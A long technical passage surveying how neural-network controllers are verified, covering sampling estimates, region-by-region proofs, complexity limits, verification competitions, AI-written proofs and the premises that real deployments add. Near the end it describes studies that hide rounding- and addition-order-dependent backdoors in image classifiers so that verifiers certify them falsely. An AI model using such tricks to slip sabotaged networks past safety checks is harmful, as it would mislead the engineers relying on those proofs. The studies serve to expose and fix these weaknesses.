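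Some versions of the estimate allow a much larger error. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method to policies with a memory of past inputs. In its worked example, about 20,700 queries estimate the violation volume to within 5 percentage points, with 99.9 per cent confidence. With that margin, the estimate could be zero even if the failing band were ten times as wide as the car's.

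Samples can also guide proofs. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then use that boundary to divide the input space. They search for regions that are provably safe or provably unsafe, refining the most probable undecided regions first. This gives a guaranteed range for the probability that the network behaves safely under a given distribution of inputs. The range remains valid even if the samples miss a fault, though it may be wider.

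### Input ranges instead of single points

Engineers often check a network only around a few chosen inputs. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, instead check requirements over whole input ranges, using a program called diffRL. Their robustness requirement is that a small change s in the input x must not change the action by more than d:

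|π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d for every x in the range and every s with all entries between −ε and ε.

Earlier tools fixed x and varied only s. CMARS, one of the controllers in the study, allocates radio capacity in a mobile network and has 19 inputs, each between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01, a check around a single point covers about 5 × 10⁻³³ of the controller's input space.

diffRL leaves x free by comparing two copies of the policy, one receiving x and the other x + s. Most solvers must be given each copy's action in advance, so diffRL lists every pair of actions that would break the requirement. For each pair, a solver searches for inputs that make the first copy select the first action and the second copy select the second. If none of these pairs is possible, the requirement holds throughout the range.

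In one version of CMARS, the solver found a lightly loaded network state where the policy allocates 3 of 30 units. Changing the inputs by at most 0.001 raises the allocation to 29. An engineer choosing test points by hand would have had little reason to pick that state.

A second controller, Aurora, sets the rate at which a computer sends data. Zangooei and colleagues checked whether small input changes could make it switch between clearly speeding up and clearly slowing down. They also checked two related requirements on how it should respond to better network conditions. Over the middle 70 per cent of each input's range, three solvers each proved that all three requirements hold. Over the full ranges, one solver found violations of all three, and the other two timed out after ten minutes.

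The first check covered the middle 70 per cent of the range of each of Aurora's nine inputs, which is only 4 per cent of the input space (0.7⁹). Every violation lies in the other 96 per cent, where at least one input is near an end of its range.

Wider ranges also leave more checks unfinished. For Pensieve, a controller that chooses video quality, most checks finished when they covered 60 to 80 per cent of each range, but many more timed out at 100 per cent. A smaller version of the network achieved nearly the same reward in training and left about 45 per cent fewer checks undecided. Some requirements that held at one stage of training failed after further training.

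These are again open-loop checks, and a violation may not lead to a failure. Because the car's policy jumps to full braking at its switching line, it violates a strict robustness requirement at every speed, although the car crashes only above 20 m/s. Passing the check does not guarantee safety either, since a policy that never brakes is perfectly robust.

### Closed-loop proofs, region by region

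*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) maps failures of the whole closed loop for decision-tree policies. Each test in the tree compares one state variable with a constant, and each leaf gives an action, so the tree divides the state space into boxes with one action each. The verifier takes a set of starting states, cuts it along the box edges, moves each piece forward one step under its own action, and repeats. Because each piece has only one action, the verifier avoids the mixed cells that arise when a switching line crosses a fixed grid.

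The pieces can still grow larger than the true reachable set. If the verifier stores them as boxes, it can cut them exactly but only approximate their motion. It can also store them as zonotopes, symmetric shapes that can have slanted sides. These follow linear motion exactly but become slightly too large when cut.

In one test task, MountainCarContinuous, a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The car starts at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4, and it fails if it doesn't reach the hilltop within 200 steps.

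To measure how many proofs failed because of the over-approximation, König and colleagues divided the range of starting positions for each of six policies into 1,024 regions. They tried to prove each region safe and simulated 1,024 runs from it.

| Result | Regions |
|---|---|
| Proof that every start reaches the goal in time | 3,407 |
| No proof, and at least one simulated run fails | 2,698 |
| No proof, and no simulated run fails | 39 |

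Simulation found a real failure in 98.6 per cent of the 2,737 regions without a proof, so over-approximation can have prevented at most 39 proofs. No number of runs can cover every starting state in a region, as a proof does, but one failing run is enough to show that the region is not wholly safe. A more precise verifier could not have proved such a region safe either. In the other 39 regions, either over-approximation blocked a valid proof or the runs missed a rare failure.

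A region with a failing run may also contain safe starting states. This makes little difference to the map, because each region is only about 0.0002 wide.

The researchers then retrained the policies, starting half of the training runs in regions without a proof. Of 60 retraining attempts, 53 produced a policy that provably reaches the goal from every starting position. The same procedure without these targeted starts succeeded in 46. The successful proofs also show that the goal is reachable from every starting position, so all the failures on the original map were policy failures.

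Over-approximation matters more on the CartPole task, where a proof must cover 200 steps of balancing. The median excess at each step is at most 0.02 per cent of a box's width. But if a box slightly overlaps a neighbouring leaf of the tree, the verifier must follow an extra piece with a different action, and these pieces accumulate. When König and colleagues split the starting states behind a first violation into 16 smaller boxes, the verifier got past the original violating step in 16 of 21 cases. It did not prove any policy safe for all 200 steps, even after retraining, and it ran out of memory in most attempts.

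Simulation therefore had to settle more of the CartPole cases. The researchers tested 21 decision trees trained by an earlier method, sampling 100 million starting states, and found real failures in 20 of the trees. One tree with a near-perfect average reward failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts. A 1,000-run evaluation would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of detecting such a fault. The remaining tree had no known failures but was not proven safe.

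The number of steps a proof covers also matters. An earlier study verified CartPole trees for ten steps. All six high-scoring policies that König and colleagues examined closely pass that check, but at least two of them fail later in the run.

### Growing a region from a single run

VESPA starts with a region and tries to prove it safe, whereas *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers* (Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani, 2019) starts with one simulated run and expands it into a region where every state has the same outcome. The method applies to closed loops that are piecewise linear, meaning that flat boundaries divide the state space into cells and one linear formula gives the next state within each cell. A ReLU network controlling a piecewise linear system has this form. So does the car if a simulator moves it in fixed time steps, because its coasting and braking formulas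 are linear and the switching line d = 2v is straight.

At the start, the known safe region is the goal, and the known unsafe region is everything outside the permitted states. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random state that it has not yet classified.
2. Simulate from there until the run enters a region already known to be safe or unsafe.
3. Expand every point on the run into a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Each polytope must stay within one cell, and the dynamics must carry it exactly onto the next. The last one must fit inside the known region.
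4. Add these polytopes to the safe or unsafe region, according to how the run ended.

All the conditions in step 3 are linear, so an ordinary linear-programming solver can handle them. Maximising the polytope's volume is not a linear problem, so the program maximises a simpler measure of its size.

The simulation determines the outcome for one state, and the linear program extends that outcome to every other state in the polytope. This proves both the safe and unsafe regions. A thin fault that no run has reached stays unclassified, whereas ε-ProVe might include it in a safe box. Under mild assumptions, the method eventually classifies every state in the interior of the two regions with probability 1, but it may take a long time to reach a thin region.

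The test system was a pendulum balancing upright next to a springy wall, with two state variables. For some small neural networks, the map showed a thin unsafe strip inside a large safe region, at angles between 0.05 and 0.10, just short of the wall. A small disturbance there could turn a successful run into a failure. Another part of the map remained unclassified no matter how long the program ran. Sadraddini and colleagues inspected the controller there and found that the pendulum kept bouncing off the wall, neither reaching the goal nor leaving the permitted range.

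Each linear program took less than 0.1 seconds on average, even for the largest network verified. But the networks were all very small, some with only four layers of two ReLU units. A polytope cannot extend beyond its cell, and a network with N units can have up to 2^N cells. Larger networks tend to have smaller cells, so each run classifies less of the state space. The researchers also trained decision trees to imitate a larger neural network. They could map the trees, but the network itself was too large for their method.

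## Computational limits of exact methods

Exact analysis solved the car problem completely with a few lines of algebra, but it quickly becomes difficult on larger problems. Sadraddini and colleagues could map only very small networks, and VESPA did not prove any CartPole policy safe for all 200 steps. Faster computers and better programs will ease some of these limits, but others are inherent in the problem, and no program can avoid them in every case.

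### Why checking one network is hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a requirement is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Running the network once is enough to check a violating input, but finding one can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle, because a network can encode the puzzle.

The standard puzzle, 3-SAT, has yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause, or to show that none exist. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of test problems that turn such puzzles into networks with one hidden layer. One way to build such a network gives each variable an input between 0 and 1 and uses two kinds of hidden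 unit:

- For the clause above, a unit computes max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c). With yes-or-no inputs, this is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network's "clause output" is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
- For each input x, two units compute max(0, x) and max(0, 2x − 1). The first minus the second is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The "binary output" adds up these differences, so it is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

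An input solves the 3-SAT puzzle if it makes the clause output at least 1 and the binary output at most 0. A verifier that could quickly find such an input in any network, or show that none exists, could therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do. A puzzle with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs only 700 hidden units.

The obvious exact method is to check every combination of active and inactive units. Fixing a combination makes the network linear, so each check is an easy linear program. But a single ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations.

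The puzzle networks are also an extreme case of a thin failure. Their violating inputs are isolated corners of the input box with no volume, so random sampling from the box will essentially never find one.

### Counting the unsafe inputs

Measuring the unsafe region is even harder. In the puzzle network, each unsafe input corresponds to exactly one solution, so counting the unsafe inputs also counts the solutions. Marzari and colleagues use a similar one-to-one match to prove that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. They assume that inputs have a fixed number of decimal places, so that the count is finite.

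Counting the solutions to a logical formula can be hard even when finding one is easy. If every clause has only two literals, a fast algorithm can find a solution whenever one exists, but counting the solutions is #P-complete. An engineer may therefore find an unsafe input to a network within seconds but have no feasible way to compute the exact size of the unsafe region.

### Runs with no time limit

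Verifying a closed loop also requires checking the system's behavior over time, and if a run can continue forever, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system will fail. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this for ReLU controllers in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, even when the physical system simply takes the controller's output as its next state.

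The proof makes the closed loop imitate a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one unless the counter is zero, or jump to another line if the counter is zero. With a suitable program, such a machine can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it will reach its STOP line.

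The closed loop has three state variables, the current line p and the two counters. For each line ℓ, the network computes a signal

a = max(0, p − ℓ + 1) − 2 max(0, p − ℓ) + max(0, p − ℓ − 1),

which is 1 if the machine is at line ℓ and 0 at any other line. In simplified form, the instructions then work as follows for a counter c:

- To add one, the network replaces c with c + a.
- To subtract one, it replaces c with max(0, c − a).
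- To jump if the counter is zero, it computes max(0, a − c), which is 1 only if the machine is at line ℓ and c is zero. It adds a multiple of this number to p.

If the unsafe region is defined as the machine's STOP line, the system enters that region exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm that could always decide safety could therefore decide whether any given machine stops, which no algorithm can do. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this using only six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state.

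More readable controllers have the same problem. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) notes that reachability is undecidable even for systems controlled by explicit rules, and Schilling and Zimmermann mention a similar proof for decision trees.

Proving safety is harder than finding failures. For a piecewise linear closed loop, a program can compute the exact reachable set after one step, two steps and so on. It will eventually find a failure if one exists, but may run forever if the system is safe. Whether such a system can fail within a fixed number of steps is decidable, although the reachable set may break into an enormous number of pieces.

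### What the worst cases leave open

These worst-case theorems show that any verifier will have difficulty with some networks, but a controller trained to brake or steer is unlikely to encode a hard logic problem. The theorems also don't give a network size above which verification fails.

It is often possible to prove safety even over unlimited time. The car's certificate, min(d − v²/10, 20 − v), takes a few lines to check and covers runs of any length. Because the general problem is undecidable, no method can find such a proof for every safe system, but a method could still find one in most cases.

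The two-counter proof also needs numbers that can grow without limit. Keeping every variable within a fixed range doesn't avoid the problem, because a number between 0 and 1 can store a counter in its decimal places. Limiting the precision as well does avoid it, because the simulation then has finitely many states and a program could in principle follow each run until it repeats. In practice, there are usually far too many states to do this.

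### How the work grows

Suppose a grid has 100 points for each state variable, each stored value takes 8 bytes, and a computer can update a billion points per second.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory | Time for one update of the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kilobytes | 10 microseconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 megabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 8 trillion terabytes | 32 million years |

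A four-rotor drone has 12 state variables. Halving the grid spacing would multiply the last row by another 4,096.

A hundred points per variable may also be too few. The car's speeds run from 0 to 20.1 m/s, so 100 equal cells are each 0.201 m/s wide, and the centre of the top cell is 19.9995 m/s. A car that starts 60 m from the wall at that speed stops a millimetre short of it. A tester who checks only the centres therefore misses the whole failing band.

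Symbolic dynamic programming needs no grid, but its lists of cases can grow even faster. Suppose there are two actions, the dynamics of each have two cases, and the current value function has k cases. Substituting the dynamics gives up to 2k cases per action. To take the maximum, the method pairs every case for one action with every case for the other and splits each pair in two, giving up to 2 × (2k)² = 8k² cases. Starting from one case, there can be up to 8 cases after one step, 512 after two, about 2 million after three and 35 trillion after four.

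Evaluating a fixed policy is easier because there is no maximum over actions. At each step, the dynamics double the number of cases and the minimum with the current margin doubles it again, so ten steps can produce up to 4¹⁰ cases, or about a million. Pruning contradictory cases can keep the actual number far lower, as it did for the car and for Sanner and colleagues' linear rover problem, but there is no guarantee that most cases will be contradictory.

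Methods that follow a set of states forward in time accumulate errors. Suppose a controller outputs u = −x/2 and the next state is x + u, so that x halves at every step. A verifier starts with x between −1 and 1 and bounds u separately, between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5, because the calculation ignores that u always has the opposite sign to x. After ten steps, the true range is ±0.001 and the computed range is ±58.

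More generally, if each step adds an error e and multiplies the existing error by L, the total after T steps is

e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

With e = 0.001 and L = 1.1, the error is 0.016 after 10 steps, 1.2 after 50 and 138 after 100. Even with L = 1.01, the error reaches 14 after 500 steps. If L is below 1, the error never exceeds e/(1 − L), however long the run. Proofs over many steps therefore depend more on keeping L small than on reducing e.

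### How tools cope, and what they give up

A verifier can preserve the link between x and u by bounding u with linear formulas in x instead of fixed numbers. In the example above, u = −x/2 is itself linear, so the computed range would be exact.

For a ReLU unit, the bounds depend on the range of its input z. If z is always positive or always negative, the unit is linear and needs no approximation. If z can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. The verifier combines such bounds layer by layer to get linear bounds on the network's output. If these are too loose, it uses branch-and-bound, which splits an uncertain unit into an active and an inactive case, both exactly linear. The method is sound and complete for a ReLU network on its own, rounding errors aside, but its run time is unpredictable because k uncertain units can produce up to 2^k cases.

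The number of uncertain units depends partly on how the network is written. Kaulen and colleagues include a set of test problems called Relusplitter, which contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more uncertain units, making the same requirement harder to verify.

Sines and exponentials cause a separate problem because no algorithm can exactly decide every formula that contains sines. This is why dReal works only to a precision δ and sometimes gives no clear verdict. Ren and colleagues note that an exact solver can give a definite answer either way if the dynamics are polynomial. However, the worst-case run time of exact methods for polynomials grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

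Ren and colleagues' own run times also rose steeply with the number of state variables. For barrier certificates with one hidden layer of 32 units, verification took 4 seconds with two variables, 5 with three and 88 with four. With six variables, verifying a certificate with a hidden layer of only 20 units took 5.5 hours. The systems differed in other ways, so the number of variables may not explain the whole increase.

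Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes reduces the error in each but requires more runs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of the ARCH competition that covers proofs about neural controllers. The tool JuliaReach needed 240 boxes for a cart on a spring, and CROWN-Reach used 1,024 for a drone. Halving a box along six variables produces 64 smaller ones, so tools try to split only along the variables that matter most.

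Engineers can also split the proof itself, as VerSAILLE does by separating the network from the dynamics. The network must then meet limits that may be stricter than necessary, so a safe controller can fail the check.

Rounding the network's inputs, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu, means that the network's size no longer limits verification. However, the proof covers only the controller with rounded inputs, and each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells to check.

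### Policies that are easier to verify

Another option is to choose a type of policy that suits the verifier, such as the decision trees that VESPA checks.

In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues test policies in which each hidden unit is an AND or an OR of selected yes-or-no inputs. A final linear layer turns the results into a score for each action. They trained these policies to imitate ordinary neural networks on 26 planning tasks, such as driving a truck along an icy road. All state variables were whole numbers within fixed limits.

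Some logic policies learned only to copy the neural network's chosen action, while others learned to reproduce its scores for every action. Within a 24-hour limit, the verifier reached a verdict on 5 of the 26 neural networks, 12 of the action-copying policies and 16 of the score-copying ones. In one task, verification took 22,528 seconds for the neural network and 43 seconds for the logic policy.

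Most of the verdicts on logic policies were "unsafe". The verifier proved four score-copying policies safe, the same number as for the original networks, but these policies performed much worse on some tasks. On one icy road, the neural network reached its goal in 93 per cent of runs, and the best score-copying policy's success rate was 70 percentage points lower. The action-copying policies generally matched the original networks, but the verifier finished less often on them.

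The performance and safety results may also come from different policies. For each task, Putrich and colleagues used the policy with the highest success rate to measure performance, but the one with the best verdict to compare verification times. A policy can be safe without being useful, because their definition of safety allows it to go round in circles forever.

The verifier timed out on 21 of the neural networks, but randomly sampled runs found unsafe behaviour in 18 of those.

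### What verifiers could prove in recent competitions

The size of a network says little about how hard it is to verify. The 2025 network competition included the following problems.

| Problem | Network parameters | Inputs | What the tool must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Small changes to one image leave its label unchanged |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Properties of the advice over ranges of encounters |
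| Yang and colleagues' safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Two conditions over the whole state space |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | A condition over a region of the state space |

Most of a network's units may stay active or stay inactive under small changes to one image, so a verifier can treat them as linear. A control certificate has to hold over a wide range of states, where many more units can switch between active and inactive.

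The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on branch-and-bound with linear bounds computed on GPUs.

The closed-loop competition uses much smaller networks, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Four tools took part in 2026. The table shows six of the problems.

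| System | State variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 50 | All four tools found a proof, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | Proofs by CROWN-Reach (135 s) and CORA (412 s) |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | All four tools found a proof, in 2.3 to 33 s |
| Drone | 12 | 50 | Proofs by CORA (33 s) and CROWN-Reach (58 min) |
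| Cart and pole | 4 | 500 | Proof by CORA for a smaller starting set (227 s) |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof for the full starting set |

The 12-variable drone was easier to verify than the four-variable cart and pole, probably because the cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run takes 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control makes the computed sets too large. They attribute the docking problem's difficulty to its nonlinear safety limit. CORA's computed set grew out of control there, even though the simulated runs looked stable.

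In the navigation task, robust training reduced CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds. This method trains the controller on sets of possible states, not just single points.

A proof for a smaller starting set can cover very little of the original problem. JuliaReach could not verify the drone from the full starting set, in which six variables each range from −0.4 to 0.4. It succeeded with a set in which each ranged from −0.004 to 0.004, which has a trillionth of the original volume. CORA's proof for the cart and pole covers 40 per cent of the range of each of four variables, or 2.6 per cent of the volume.

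Finding failures was often much quicker. For example, three tools each took under seven seconds to find a run in which a simulated aeroplane with 12 state variables broke its safety limits.

The 2026 competition reused all 12 problems from 2025, and the verdicts hardly changed. The main improvement was in speed. For example, JuliaReach's proof for a double pendulum took 14 minutes, down from 40.

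All these proofs cover a fixed number of steps. A Lyapunov function removes that limit. It is a quantity, similar to energy, that falls along every run until the system reaches its target. Proving that it falls at every state in a suitable region covers runs of any length that start there, so errors cannot build up from step to step.

The drone stability problem in the 2025 competition uses a simplified drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The α,β-CROWN team reports that, when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, it cut the problem size and run time by more than half with a new way of discarding parts of the search already proved safe. To keep the problem piecewise linear, the team replaced the drone's equations with a small neural network, so a proof applies only to that approximation.

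### Proofs written by AI

Some proofs about controllers take a long time because people have to write them. For example, Jeannin and colleagues had to prove that their formulas for safe advice were correct before they could check the ACAS X table.

Language models have greatly reduced the labor needed for comparable work on software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. For comparison, verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. One group of proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size.

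Reducing the effort of writing proofs should help most with the parts of a controller proof that rest on a general argument. These include proving that certain limits on the actions keep a system safe, as VerSAILLE requires, and finding a certificate for a system with well-understood dynamics. AI could also help to check the verification tools themselves. In the 2025 network competition, three tools gave 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 55 of them from a tool not claimed to be sound. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

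Proofs about a neural network's weights are less likely to become easy than proofs about a software library. Programmers have reasons for writing a library as they do, and a proof can often follow them. Training produces thousands of numbers without such reasons, so a proof may have to work through the network piece by piece. Teuber and colleagues could reuse an existing proof about the aircraft's motion, but analysing a single VCAS network could still take hours.

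Some safe networks may have no short proof of safety. If every safe ReLU network had a proof whose length grew only polynomially with the network's size, the problem classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

For any fixed set of sound, checkable proof rules, some closed loops are safe over an unbounded time horizon but cannot be proved safe. If every safe loop had a proof, a program could decide safety by simulating the system from its starting state while listing every possible proof, until it found either a failure or a proof of safety. Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem rules out such a program.

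An AI system could still find a better certificate for a particular controller, or a way to divide its proof into easier parts. But an unsafe controller needs repair before anyone can prove it safe. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the software libraries first, and six of the eight VCAS networks would need similar repairs.

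## What a safety check on a deployed controller can rely on

A proof that a controller is safe is a proof about equations. Applying it to a real system takes six more premises:

- The real system moves as the model predicts.
- The sensors report the true state.
- The controller acts at the moments the model assumes.
- The deployed computer produces the same outputs as the network in the proof.
- The requirement in the proof rules out everything that people need it to rule out.
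- The system stays within the range of states that the proof covers.

The proof does not establish any of these six premises. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 6 per cent, even if the proof contains no mistakes.

The car's two-second braking rule is safe up to 20 m/s if all the premises hold. The table shows the speeds at which the rule remains safe from any starting distance outside the braking zone when one premise is slightly off.

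| Premise | Departure | Safe speeds (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Brakes deliver 4.9 m/s², not 5 | Up to 19.6 |
| Sensing | Speed reads 1 per cent too low | Up to 19.8 |
| Sensing | Distance reads 0.5 m too long | 0.25 to 19.75 |
| Timing | Controller acts only every 0.1 s | Up to 19 |
| Arithmetic | Computer uses 32-bit numbers | Up to 20, less about 0.000002 |
| Requirement | Car must stop 1 m short of the wall | 0.51 to 19.49 |
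| All of these at once | | 0.84 to 17.59 |

The faulty distance sensor also causes failures at the low end of the speed range, where the original policy had none. A car moving at 0.2 m/s starts braking when the reading falls to 0.4 m, but by then it has reached the wall.

### Dynamics and sensing

Curcio and colleagues tested the first premise by flying a drone with a mathematically certified controller. The certificate was based on a linear model and didn't cover anything outside that model, including modelling errors and wind. In the drone manufacturer's detailed simulator, the certified controller performed about as well as two neural policies supported only by statistical evidence. On the real drone, it took longer to complete the course, and it failed when the researchers turned on a powerful fan. The proof was correct for the linear model, and the researchers attribute these results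 mainly to the mismatch between that model and the real drone.

One remedy is to build an error allowance into the model. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, Wang and Zhu fit a formula for the dynamics to recorded data, then widen each prediction by ±ε, with ε large enough to cover every error in the recordings. Their verifier checks every next state in that interval. The guarantee depends on ε, which is only an estimate. If each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the interval, a 200-step run has an 82 per cent chance of staying inside it throughout.

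Sensor errors need a similar allowance. GS and colleagues' navigation policy failed far more often with noisy measurements, so a proof that assumed perfect measurements would have been little evidence of its safety under noise. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend the kind of proof used for the VCAS networks to cover errors in sensing, actuation and computation. They treat control as a game in which one player chooses the actions and an opponent introduces the errors. A proof that the first player can always stay safe covers every combination of errors within the stated limits.

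### Timing

The 20 m/s limit assumes that the car starts braking at exactly d = 2v. If the controller acts only every 0.1 seconds, the car may pass that point just after one reading and travel another 0.1v metres before the next. That leaves 1.9v metres for braking, and the car needs v²/10 metres, so it is sure to stop in time only if v ≤ 19 m/s. In general, a total delay of τ seconds lowers the limit to 20 − 10τ m/s. If the brakes also took 0.2 seconds to respond, the limit would be 17 m/s.

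The delay also changes the shape of the unsafe region. From 60 m, whether a car brakes late depends on where its readings happen to fall:

| Speed (m/s) | Distance when braking starts (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3 | 36.84 | 37.25 | −0.41 |
| 19.5 | 38.55 | 38.03 | 0.53 |
| 19.9 | 38.11 | 39.60 | −1.49 |
| 20.0 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 0.00 |

The policy now fails from about 19.22 to 19.35 m/s and again from about 19.60 m/s upwards, except at exactly 20 m/s. These two bands make up 3.1 per cent of the speed range, six times the original share. A tester who repeatedly halves the interval between a pass at 15 m/s and a crash at 20.1 m/s will find the edge at 19.60 m/s but miss the lower band. Raising the warning time from 2 to 2.11 seconds removes both bands.

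Small timing errors in conventional software have been fatal. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, cite a faulty air-defence missile system that led to the deaths of military personnel. That system, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia in 1991, counted time in tenths of a second, but 0.1 has no exact binary form. After the system had run continuously for about 100 hours, its clock was off by a third of a second, so it looked for an incoming missile in the wrong place.

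### The requirement and the verified range

A proof cannot show that a requirement is missing. The car meets its requirement, d ≥ 0, even if it stops with its bumper against the wall. The requirement also doesn't cover traffic behind the car, so a policy that brakes fully at random on a motorway would pass. A less artificial example comes from aviation, where Bak and Tran found that ACAS Xu could meet a requirement to reduce the total number of collisions and still cause some itself.

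The last premise can fail even if nobody changes the controller. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket flew with guidance software written for its predecessor, Ariane 4. One value, which depended on horizontal speed, had to fit into a 16-bit integer. It always fit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and the value overflowed. The guidance units shut down and the rocket was lost. Bak and Tran's proof for ACAS Xu has a similar limit. It covers only cases where the pilot's own aircraft flies between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, so it no longer applies if the pilot slows to 900 ft/s.

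### Arithmetic

Most verifiers analyse networks as if they calculated with real numbers, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number stores 24 significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. Working from left to right, a computer therefore gets 0 for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ but 1 for 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. Graphics processors often split a long sum into parts and add them in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

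Even a simple function can lose a property that a proof relies on when a computer evaluates it in 32-bit arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x rises. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but slightly less at x = 15.000003.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding could invalidate the results of a verifier described as exact. They used MIPVerify to prove that no small change to an image would alter the label an image classifier gave it. They dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded, used the verifier to find the nearby image closest to being mislabelled, and made tiny random changes to that image. They tested 64 images on each of five implementations of the same calculation. In 82 of these 320 cases, the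 deployed network mislabelled an image that the verifier had proved it would label correctly. A fast method called Winograd convolution accounted for 32 of the 82 failures.

Jia and Rinard warn that proving a slightly stronger property than the one claimed gives no guarantee unless somebody has bounded the rounding error. For example, an engineer who verifies changes of up to 0.1 would still need that bound to guarantee safety up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and signals to fixed multiples of a step size, with steps large enough that rounding the result removes any error.

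More recent verifiers have the same weakness. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested ten configurations of well-known tools, including several of β-CROWN, part of the α,β-CROWN tool that won the 2025 network competition. They hid small sums like the one above inside an image classifier, so that the sum's result could switch the network to wrong answers. One such network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 0.11 per cent when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed them in batches of ten on the same graphics processor.

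All ten configurations missed the backdoor that depended on precision. Three other backdoors depended on the order of addition. All ten configurations detected the easiest of these, four detected the middle one, and none detected the hardest, although it never activated in the eight environments tested. Szász and colleagues prove that if the order of addition may vary, the usual methods for bounding a network's output can exclude a value that the deployed network produces. The bounds become reliable if the deployed computer always uses one fixed order and the verifier follows it exactly, with the same precision and rounding.

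These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and ordinary ones seem much less vulnerable. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates from a certifier that is formally verified but assumes real-number arithmetic. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found none for any test image at the standard perturbation sizes. False certificates did exist for specially constructed images, but only for perturbations of about two millionths or less.

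Murray then added a million to every signal in the last hidden layer of one network and subtracted its effect in the next. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but 24 of those approvals were false. Similar changes to the other two networks, with constants of three and four million, produced 204 and 370 false approvals. Murray's own certifier adds a proven bound on the rounding error to the original check. It takes milliseconds per image and rejects every certificate that the searches had refuted.

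The effect of rounding on a controller depends on what happens at a switching point. Rounding moves the car's braking point by a few millionths of a metre, so a millimetre of extra clearance is more than enough. ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the best score, so when two scores are almost equal, even a tiny rounding error can change a left turn into a right turn. A closed-loop proof can allow for this by treating both advisories as possible whenever the scores are closer than the rounding error. The size of that error has to be calculated from the network's actual weights, as Murray's sabotaged networks show.

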